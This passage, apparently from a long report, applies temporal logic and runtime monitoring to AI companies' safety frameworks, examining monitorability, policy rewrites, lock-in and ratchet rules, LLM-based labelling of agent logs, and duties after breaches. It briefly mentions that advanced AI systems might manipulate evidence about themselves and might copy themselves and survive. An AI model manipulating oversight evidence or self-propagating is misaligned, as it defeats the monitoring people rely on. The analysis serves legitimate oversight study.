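Bauer and colleagues give a requirement one of three verdicts on a finite record. The verdict is false if the record is a bad prefix, true if every continuation of the record satisfies the requirement, and undecided in all other cases. A record α that gets the verdict true for a requirement P is a good prefix, which no continuation β can spoil:

∀β (αβ ⊨ P)

One worked example is the rule that a program must not start any parallel tasks until it has finished setting itself up, written ¬spawn U init. The monitor, a small program that reads the record as it grows, has three states. It begins at undecided, moves to false if a task starts too early, and moves to true if the setup finishes first. After either move it can stop. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give a program that is still setting up the same verdict as one that has finished setup safely,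 or the same verdict as one that has broken the rule.

The same three-state monitor works for OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until it has adequate safeguards, whether "until" is strong or weak. The two readings differ only if the company waits forever, so no finite record can show that OpenAI kept the weak promise and broken the strong one. Whether OpenAI's halt clause includes a promise to specify safeguards still matters to the people deciding what to work on.

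Checking a policy one clause at a time can miss a verdict. The two contradictory promises, to release a model for good one day and to withdraw it for good one day, are each undecided after every record, but the verdict on both together is false before anything has happened. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses the opposite case. The verdict on "at some point a is true, or at some point a is false" is true on an empty record, although both halves are undecided.

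### Promises that no record can settle

Suppose a company promises that whenever someone reports a flaw in its safeguards, it will eventually fix it:

G (reported → F fixed)

No finite record of events can settle whether the company has kept its promise. The company could still keep it by fixing everything next month, if nobody reports another flaw after that, or break it by receiving a new report next month and never fixing anything again. The verdict is therefore undecided even for a company that has ignored fifty reports for ten years, or one that has fixed a thousand within a day. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for a requirement of this form.

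In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed that a requirement is monitorable after a given record if some possible sequence of further events would produce a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call a requirement monitorable, without qualification, if this holds after every possible record. Amjad and colleagues contrast that with a weaker notion, often attributed to Pnueli and Zaks, which requires only that at least one possible record would produce a verdict.

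The difference between the weak and strict senses matters when a promise can be kept in more than one way. Suppose a company promises either to publish a security plan in month 2 or to keep holding reviews forever. The promise is monitorable in the weak sense because publishing the plan in month 2 would show that the company had kept it. If month 2 passes without a plan, the company can keep its promise only by holding reviews forever, and no later record can show whether it has done so. The strict sense is more useful for someone drafting a policy because it rules out promises that can become uncheckable partway through.

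Every safety property is monitorable in the strict sense, but a record of events can settle a promise like G safeguarded ("always safeguarded") only by showing a violation. Anthropic's undated plan to share policy recommendations, F shared ("eventually shared"), can be settled only by showing that it was kept, and one dated email sending them to a policymaker would be enough.

Even a monitorable promise may never get a verdict. Bauer and colleagues have an example that fits a pause. Suppose that until safeguards work, a model must be either paused or in restricted testing, and that if they never work, it must have been paused the whole time:

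((paused ∨ restricted) U safeguarded) ∨ G paused

The arrival of the safeguards would show that this promise was kept, and an unrestricted release before then would show that it was broken. If the safeguards never arrive, a company that pauses its model forever keeps the promise and one that tests its model forever breaks it, but the verdict for both is "undecided" every month.

Requirements that no record can settle are common in engineering. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on a public collection of specifications from real projects. Of 97 usable formulas in Pnueli's logic, 43 produced a monitor that could only return "undecided" (elsewhere in the paper the figure is 44). The engineers may have had good reason to write these formulas, because a model checker can handle them if it has a description of the system. An AI company's critics have no such description, so they need the commitment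 to include a deadline, such as G (reported → F≤30 fixed). Without a deadline, they can still count how many flaws the company fixes. If it has fixed three of fifty reported flaws in a year, that is good evidence about how seriously it takes the promise, whatever the formal verdict.

### One monitor, month by month

Suppose the company in the invented history promises that whenever its standing finding is that the model is above the threshold, safeguards will be in place within two months:

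G (determined → F≤2 safeguarded)

The monitor reads two entries each month and records which obligations the company still has to meet. Computer scientists call this method formula progression. It splits a requirement into what must be true now and what must be true from the next moment on, and carries the second part forward.

| Month | determined | safeguarded | Still owed at the end of the month | Verdict |
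|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | – | – | Nothing | Undecided |
| 6 | yes | – | Safeguards by month 8 | Undecided |
| 7 to 9 | yes | yes | Nothing | Undecided |
| 10 | yes | – | Safeguards by month 12 | Undecided |
| 11 | – | – | Safeguards by month 12 | Undecided |
| 12 | – | – | Safeguards, now too late | False |

The lapse in month 10 causes the breach, but the company could still repair it until the end of month 12. By then the model has lost the dangerous ability, and a company might reasonably object that it no longer needed the safeguards. The formula makes no allowance for that. With a release condition, F≤2 (safeguarded ∨ ¬determined), the debt would disappear in month 11 and the verdict would stay undecided. (The company also rewrites its policy in month 12, but this monitor applies the old text.)

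The note of what the company still owes is more informative than the verdict. The verdict is undecided both in month 9, when the company has done everything required so far, and in month 11, when it is one month from a breach. An auditor who reported only verdicts would give no warning before month 12.

This monitor never reads the column for *above*, which nobody could have filled in correctly in months 3 and 4.

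### Who sees the record

A member of the public following the invented company would see the release in month 8 and the rewritten policy in month 12. They would learn of other events only if the company chose to announce them. Real observers also differ in what they can see. The table shows what Anthropic commits to letting each group see under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Part of the record | The public | Outside reviewers of a Risk Report | Anthropic's staff |
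|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy and list of changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text of a Risk Report | With redactions, each of which Anthropic discloses | Everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights | Unredacted for at least 200 people, minimally redacted for everyone with regular clearance |
| Staff reports of possible violations | No promise, though Anthropic may announce a serious, substantiated case | No promise | Those who receive the reports; the board gets quarterly updates |
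| Findings of the yearly review of procedure | No promise | No promise | No promise |

Anthropic may redact a report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. It aims to give a short justification for each redaction, but warns that many of these justifications will be very general. A public reader therefore knows that something is missing but may not know whether it matters. Anthropic will ask outside reviewers to publish their view on whether the redactions are justified and whether any of the hidden passages bear on their disagreements with the report. Reviewers may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

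But a Risk Report is the company's own account of its conduct. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but doesn't promise them access to the underlying logs. If staff switched off a safeguard for a weekend and the report left it out, a reviewer who had only the report couldn't tell. Employees might notice, and they can report a suspected violation anonymously. They can also choose who receives the complaint, so one about the Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't have to go to that officer. The policy also relies on staff to object if the public version of a Risk Report conceals too much.

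About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could check that a Risk Report came out within six months of the last one and that the board received it, but not whether its assessment of the risk was right. This limit is sensible, because a record can show whether a dated event took place far more easily than whether a judgement was sound. The weakness is that Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings, so a missed step could stay private even after the reviewer had found it.

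*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that see only part of what happens. One means that the observer will never see the requirement either satisfied or violated. Another means that the answer is unknown but the observer will never see a violation. The public is in that position when a company makes promises about security controls it doesn't describe, and waiting another year for evidence won't help.

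The public can check promises about publication much more easily, because keeping such a promise creates evidence that it was kept. Anyone can note the date of a Risk Report, or check that Anthropic posted a new version of its policy by the day it took effect. Anthropic also promises to keep its past Roadmaps online, so readers can check whether a goal has become easier.

### What happened when researchers formalized privacy law

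Auditors of hospitals and banks face similar problems, with rules much older than frontier safety frameworks. In 2010 Henry DeYoung and colleagues translated into temporal logic every clause about transmitting personal information in two American privacy laws, the HIPAA Privacy Rule for health records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial records. Datta and colleagues (2011) describe this as the first complete formalization of the two laws. They also argue that enforcing such rules requires audits as well as access controls. For example, a password on a patient's file can't make a hospital answer the patient's letter.

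Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, turned the formulas into an auditing method. One of their examples is a rule that a hospital may send out a patient's health information only if it goes to the patient's doctor for treatment, or if the patient has consented. Leaving out the details of who sends what to whom, the rule is:

G (sent → ((doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ O consented))

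A computer can look up whether the recipient of a message is the patient's doctor and whether a consent is on file. Garg and colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether the message's purpose counts as treatment, and they call statements of this kind subjective. Another subjective statement is that a hospital believes a patient's death was suspicious, a belief that would permit it to send information to the police.

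The method also allows for gaps in the log, so each basic statement can be true, false or unknown. A dash in the invented history means that a statement is false, but in a real file it might mean only that nobody wrote anything down. An auditor who confused the two could accuse a hospital of acting without consent when the consent form was stored in another building. The program checks as much of the policy as it can from the log and returns the rest as a list of open questions. It runs again when more of the log arrives or a person answers some of the questions. Garg and colleagues proved that the program always finishes, and that a fuller log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the remaining part.

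By one estimate, a computer could settle every basic statement in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting information, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the remaining 43 clauses, just over half, a person would have to settle more than a fifth of the statements. Even a high percentage can be misleading, since a single subjective statement can decide the case. If a hospital sends a file to the police, a computer might confirm the date, sender, recipient and contents, but the legality of the disclosure could still depend on what the hospital believed about a death.

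In another of their examples, an organization must answer a person's request for their own records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. A computer can count the days, but someone has to judge whether an earlier answer was feasible. Auditors would need the same combination of counting and judgment to check a company's promise to act "promptly, and in any case within 30 days."

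David Basin and colleagues took a similar approach with MonPoly, a tool that reads a log and lists the violations of a policy. Its formulas combine time limits with statements about every customer or file. Apart from an "always" at the front, any part of a formula that refers to the future must have a time limit, so an auditor couldn't enter a promise like G (reported → F fixed) without adding a deadline.

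Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a risky internal model also combines a checkable statement with a subjective one. An auditor could use a computer to check the dates of the finding and the analysis, but would have to judge whether a model "could pose" risks that "significantly exceed" those of earlier models.

### Using language models to label events

Much of a company's record consists of emails, meeting notes and chat messages. Someone has to turn these into a table of true and false statements before a monitor can use them. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested whether language models could do this. The paper is aimed at businesses that build products on AI models and need to enforce rules such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed". It did not cover safety frameworks or the conduct of AI companies.

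In one method, a language model reads each step of a log and labels which basic statements are true. An ordinary program then checks a temporal formula against the labels by formula progression. The version used for auditing starts afresh after each verdict so that it can catch later violations too. The alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations.

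The researchers compared the two approaches on logs of AI agents in three simulated settings. In the first, agents delivered 20 packages by truck under rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". In the second, they cooked a meal and had to examine each item in the step after picking it up. In the third, a science exercise, they had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. One group of judges received only the log and the rules, another also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third received the examples plus a correct list of the statements that were true at each step. The researchers ran each approach 40 times and scored it with a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms.

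Labelling followed by a formula performed best throughout. With a small model doing the labelling, it beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order and timing of events as well as with recognizing them. The six labelling models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their labels were 98% to 99% accurate in the science setting and 77% to 79% accurate in the truck setting. In the cooking setting, Qwen's labels were 87% accurate and the other models' were 98% or 99% accurate.

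The comparison favors the formulas because the researchers defined the right answer as the output of their own monitor when it had perfect labels. If they had mistranslated a rule, a judge who understood the English correctly would have lost points. The test therefore measures how well each approach reproduces the formula's result, not how faithful the formula is to the rule. The researchers warn that a formula can miss much of what a social rule means.

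A second experiment tested the difficulty with time separately. Models read randomly generated logs, with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and had to say whether one event ever followed another. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. The gap between the two events ranged from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps and fell nearly to the level of guessing. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple rule, but their accuracy also fell as the gap grew when the rule had 16 branching sequences of events. Accuracy fell too when models had to check up to 20 rules at once, or when each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the formula, made no reliable difference.

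The models named in the paper are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact distances are probably out of date. A current model with access to a computer could also write a short program to do the checking, which the researchers suggest as future work. This would still separate reading events from reasoning about time.

To prevent violations, their program also sampled what an agent might do over the next three steps. If a violation looked likely, the program chose the best of five possible responses, added a reminder of the rule, or handed over to a copy of the model instructed only to comply. For every model in every setting, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Similarly, a company's monitor could record the deadline "safeguards by month 12" and send a warning in month 11.

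Labelling errors would be a serious problem in an audit of a company. The invented history has 72 entries, six for each of twelve months. If a labeller got each entry right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole table right slightly less than half the time. At 78%, it would almost never get the whole table right. For a promise with "always" in it, one wrong label can produce a false accusation, so a person would have to check the evidence behind every reported violation. This is feasible because the method also outputs the steps that led to each verdict. Violations that the labeller missed would be harder to find.

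The labels would also be harder to assign. It is fairly easy to tell whether an agent has picked up a knife, but "safeguards are adequate" is the kind of statement that Garg and colleagues left for people to judge. It would be more useful to have a language model look for dated acts, such as a signature, a test run or a message to the board.

Anthropic already plans something similar as part of its response to the research-automation threshold. It intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. If Anthropic let an auditor see these logs, they would provide a far better record than a Risk Report does. But some of the AI systems searching the logs might be closely related to the systems whose behaviour the logs describe. In its recommendations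 for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level of ability may be able to manipulate evidence about themselves, and it calls for very high standards of evidence in response.

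## Policies that can be changed, waived or broken

Companies rewrite their policies, so an auditor with a complete log of a company's conduct would still need to know which promises applied on which day. Anthropic and OpenAI each call their framework a "living document", and Google promises to review its own at least once a year.

An "always" in such a text lasts only as long as the version that contains it. Suppose the company in the invented history promises in month 7 to keep its safeguards running, and *rewritten* is true in a month when a new version without that promise takes effect. The promise then amounts to less than G safeguarded:

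safeguarded W rewritten

The lapse in month 10 breaks this promise, because the company doesn't rewrite its policy until month 12, and a rewrite can't undo an earlier breach. If the company had rewritten the policy in month 9, the same lapse wouldn't have broken the promise, though it would have been just as dangerous. Ending a promise by rewriting it takes only a decision by the company, unlike making its safeguards work.

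### Notice, lock-in and ratchet

A company can limit its own freedom to rewrite. A notice rule makes it announce each change some time in advance, say 90 days. A lock-in rule forbids it to weaken a duty after something has triggered the duty and before the company has fulfilled it. A ratchet forbids any weakening at all. If *weakened* is true on a day when a new version relaxes the duty, and time runs in days, the rules are:

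Notice: G (rewritten → O≥90 announced)

Lock-in: G (determined → (¬weakened W safeguarded))

Ratchet: G ¬weakened

Here O≥90 announced means that the company announced this particular change at least 90 days ago.

Lock-in is aimed at the most obvious abuse, in which a company finds that its model is above a threshold, discovers what the safeguards would cost, and raises the threshold. Notice gives staff, customers and lawmakers time to object, but doesn't prevent the change. The ratchet prevents it, but also stops a company from dropping a requirement that has proved useless.

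A ratchet also needs a test for which of two versions is weaker. In logic, a new version is at least as strong as the old one if every history that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. By this test, Anthropic weakened its policy when it extended its evaluation interval from three months to six, since a company can meet the six-month limit while missing the three-month one. But a version that drops a pause and adds a published report is neither stronger nor weaker than the old one, because a company could satisfy either version while violating the other. A strict ratchet would rule out that exchange even if the report did more good than the pause.

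All three rules have to protect themselves. If a company may delete its notice rule overnight, it can change everything else the next morning.

Anthropic has a weak notice rule. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect the day it is published. Version 2.2 was slightly stricter, since in it Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. OpenAI's framework has no notice rule. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

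Neither text contains a lock-in rule or a ratchet. Google may revise its alert thresholds even after a model has reached them, which is the opposite of lock-in. Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to lock-in, because the company had to stop training before it could revise a warning test that a model had triggered. Anthropic's current promise of "equally or more robust measures" is not a ratchet on the policy because it covers only the protections, so the company could delete the promise without breaking it.

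### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The change log in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions in less than three years. The last column of the table is an outsider's judgement of the change listed, not the whole version.

| Version | Date | A notable change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Weaker |
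| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Weaker |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports and a Roadmap arrive; the general promise to pause goes | Not comparable |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic may consider pausing even where no commitment requires it | Unchanged |
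| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | At least 200 employees, no longer all regular-clearance staff, see unredacted Risk Reports | Weaker |

Version 2.1 dropped a precedence requirement. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would never have a model without knowing what to look for next. It dropped this promise because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is fair, but the new promise is weaker. The old one required Anthropic to produce tests, while the new one allows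 it to reconsider the list and change nothing.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the standard must stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through bypassing the filters than through stealing the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

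That may be right, but a company invites suspicion when it narrows a standard a week before having to meet it. The lock-in formula above would not have stopped Anthropic, because it takes effect only when the company determines that a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had. To prevent this kind of change, lock-in would have to start earlier, for instance when the company begins preparing the safeguards.

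### From a pause to promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's early wording, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, was that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran its safety procedures. The promise had exceptions from the start. As GovAI recounts, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. Roughly, for deployment:

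Version 1: ¬deployed W (protected ∨ emergency)

Version 2: ¬deployed W (protected ∨ outpaced)

Version 3.0 dropped this promise. Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its announcement added that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would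 defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky, whose primer had popularised if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 and defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, which worked because he couldn't untie himself.

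GovAI's analysts agreed that the collective problem is real but listed several objections. Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, so some readers now trust its other promises less. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report stating that the risk is too high and giving reasons for going ahead would attract far less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. And if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

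They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. If a company kept its pause promise and then used the exception, it would have a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot. Openly dropping the promise seemed better. This is a good argument for candour in 2026, but it doesn't answer the complaint about trust, because Anthropic could have been equally candid in 2023 about how easily the promise could end.

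The new arrangement also reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could loosen them if rivals were careless. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it is now free to continue where the old rule would have kept the pause in place.

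### How a belief can end a delay

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads starts when it has, or will imminently have, a model past the research-automation threshold (*capable*) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one (*alone*). The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained (*contained*), or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If B p means that the company believes p, one reading is:

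G ((capable ∧ alone) → (delayed W (contained ∨ ¬B lead)))

Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false, so the delay can end while Anthropic is still far ahead. The position of the negation also matters. The formula B ¬lead would mean that Anthropic believes it has no significant lead, whereas ¬B lead is weaker because it is also true if Anthropic has become unsure.

| Invented situation | Is there a lead? | Does the company believe so? | Duty to delay |
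|---|---|---|---|
| A rival has secretly caught up | No | Yes | Continues |
| A rival falsely announces a breakthrough, and the company believes it | Yes | No | Ends |
| Reports conflict, and the company can't decide | Yes | Neither way | Ends |

Under this clause, doubt about a rival ends a duty, whereas doubt about whether a model is dangerous can start one, as with OpenAI's Astra. The clause is also harder to start than to stop, because starting it takes "clear evidence" and stopping it takes only the loss of a belief. A stricter version would require clear evidence to stop it too. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its judgement.

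A second clause covers the case where competitors have such models too. If *all* of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. Because of the word "all", the clause doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make such an argument. Suppose three rivals have models past the threshold, and two have excellent protections while the third has almost none. Anthropic is no longer alone, so its promise to delay while it leads doesn't apply, and neither does its promise to match its rivals. It would still have to make "a significant effort" to copy any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but it wouldn't necessarily have to delay.

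This is also the most dangerous of the three situations. The gap follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since a delay does the least good when a reckless competitor continues anyway. But no clause requires a delay in the circumstances that the old pause, subject to its exception, would have covered. Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases outside these clauses.

Anthropic did slow down in November 2026. It announced on 10 November that it had met the research-automation threshold, and Zinner reports that it was still "evaluating the implications" afterwards. On 30 November it said that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve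 safety*). Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes, not as keeping a promise to delay. If no clause in its policy required the delay, Anthropic can resume in January or later without meeting any condition in that policy.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025, in version 2 of its framework. (The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, on the grounds that it doesn't fit OpenAI's definition, and gave safety drills a lower priority.) If another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,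 acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's:

G (lowered → (O confirmed ∧ ¬riskier ∧ acknowledged ∧ stricter))

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The clause is tighter in one respect than the exception in Anthropic's second version, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has passed a threshold, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass one. Outsiders would also learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had used the clause.

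The weak point is what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on some scale and a rival's score 5. OpenAI lowers its own to 6, the rival drops to 3, and OpenAI then drops to 4. Each step might add little risk, and OpenAI's safeguards would still score higher than the rival's throughout, yet they would have fallen by half. Google's rule for successive model versions would help. If OpenAI compared each adjustment with the original safeguards instead of the latest ones, it would count the combined effect of the small steps.

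"More protective than the other AI developer" is also a weak requirement when there are several developers, because OpenAI has to be more protective only than the one whose conduct justified the change. GovAI's worry about Anthropic's old exception applies to OpenAI too, since a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find that doing so would add little to the risk.

### What California's law adds

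California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives these promises some legal force. A large developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days:

G (modified → F≤30 (published ∧ justified))

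The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is complying with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law therefore punishes a company for breaking a promise that is still in its framework, but generally not for taking the promise out. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds and safeguards, but the statute lets the company decide how strict to be. The statute contains no lock-in rule and no ratchet, and it gives the company 30 days after a change to publish it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect. Anthropic's practice is better on this point. It publishes changes by their effective date and offers marked-up comparisons of the recent versions on its website, and its August Risk Report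 has a section on what changed since the previous report.

Which document the legal duty covers also matters. Anthropic says it meets such requirements through documents including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI has had a separate document for Californian and European law since May 2026. The state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, although a false statement about it could still be illegal if it misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

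### Duties left over from an older version

If the company in the invented history has promised safeguards within two months of a finding, the lapse in month 10 leaves it owing them by the end of month 12. But a new version, without this promise, takes effect in month 12. Either the old debt survives the rewrite or it disappears:

Survives: G (determined → F≤2 safeguarded)

Disappears: G (determined → F≤2 (safeguarded ∨ rewritten))

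The company is in breach under the first formula but not under the second. Neither Anthropic's version 3.4 nor OpenAI's framework has a rule for such cases.

Anthropic came close to a dispute over whether a duty survives a change of policy. If it had found on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would have required a written case that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, had no such requirement. If Anthropic had not finished the case by then, it could have argued that it no longer had to, and its critics could have replied that the duty arose on 10 February and still applied.

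The critics would have had the better argument, because people rely on a promise most after its condition has come true, and a company that can cancel the duty at that point has promised very little. For acts that take a long time, such as a training run, a sensible rule would apply new restrictions from the day they take effect, even to runs already under way, and keep duties that have already arisen in force until the company fulfils them. SB 53's duty to comply is most naturally read as referring to the version of the policy in force at the time of the act, so a later rewrite would not excuse an earlier breach. But a change can go unpublished for up to 30 days, and during that time outsiders could be checking the company against the wrong text.

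### Chisholm's puzzle

Some duties arise only because someone has failed in another duty. In "Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic" (1963), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they cause trouble for the logic of obligation. His example has four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
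4. He doesn't go.

These statements are plainly consistent, and none follows from the others. In the standard logic of obligation, "it ought to be that p" means roughly that p is true in every ideal world, where everyone does what they should. Statements 1 and 2 then imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, because in every ideal world he goes and tells them. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them, and the standard logic doesn't allow both.

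Statements 2 and 3 put "ought" in different places. Making them match removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If statement 2 becomes "if he goes, he ought to tell them", it follows trivially from the fact that he doesn't go. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows trivially from statement 1, since he goes in every ideal world.

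Temporal logic avoids the contradiction, because it can place the breach in one month and the repair in the next. Suppose a policy forbids breaches and also requires the company to repair any breach within a month. Three invented companies do as follows:

| Company | No breach: G ¬breach | Repair: G (breach → F≤1 repaired) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits a breach | True | True | True |
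| Commits a breach and repairs it in time | False | True | False |
| Commits a breach and never repairs it | False | False | False |

The last column is the same as the "no breach" column. A company that never commits a breach satisfies the repair duty vacuously, so adding that duty does not change which histories satisfy the whole policy. This is another form of Chisholm's problem of the pointless statement. Joining the two duties with "or" is no better, because the result matches the repair column, and a company that repairs its breaches then satisfies the policy just as well as one that never had any.

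Most people would rank the three companies in the order of the table. A single formula can't do this, because it only separates histories that satisfy it from those that don't. An auditor could count the clauses each company satisfied, which gives the right order here (two, one and none), but the count depends on how the drafter divided the policy into clauses. Logicians have built the ranking into the logic instead. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ordering possible worlds from better to worse. A person's duty after a breach is then whatever happens in the best worlds that contain the breach. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2006) introduced an operator, ⊗, for chains of duties. The formula p ⊗ q means that p is required and that, if p fails, q is required to make up for it.

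### What the frameworks require after a breach

An older version of Anthropic's policy contained a chain of this kind. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't possible either, it had to withdraw the model from use and replace it with a less capable one. For deployment:

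standard ⊗ interim ⊗ withdrawn

For security, the last resort was to delete the weights. Each step was a specific action, so staff would have known what to do after each failure. Version 3.4 has no such sequence of steps.

Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an investigation substantiates a staff report of a violation. OpenAI's promise uses the same words but is broader, because it covers violations that the company identifies in any way. Read literally, Anthropic's clause wouldn't apply to a missed step that only the yearly outside review had found, though it would be strange for the company to ignore one.

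Neither company defines "proportional" or sets a deadline for the correction. If a company released a dangerous model without safeguards, "proportional" might mean withdrawing it the same day, or adding safeguards over the following month and retraining the staff responsible. Neither text requires the company to tell the public. A company can't list every possible breach in advance, but it could list the worst ones. Anthropic's older chain shows that such a list can be short.

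Anthropic handles one kind of departure from its plans in a different way. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report:

G (matching ∨ F reported)

Under this clause, a company can switch off a safeguard and report the change later without breaking the policy. If the clause used ⊗ in place of "or", the same company would have committed a breach and then partly made up for it. The public would read the same report, but only with ⊗ would it be an admission of failure, and only then could a law like SB 53 lead to a penalty. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The "or" is reasonable for small adjustments, which companies make all the time and shouldn't have to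 treat as violations. For a safeguard that the company's argument for safety depends on, ⊗ would be better.

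## Writing requirements: lessons from formal verification

Engineers have been writing requirements in temporal logic for more than forty years, and some have studied the mistakes people make. They have found that most requirements take one of a few simple forms, that trained people often write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended, and that a requirement can pass every check because the situation it covers never arose.

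### A few patterns cover most requirements

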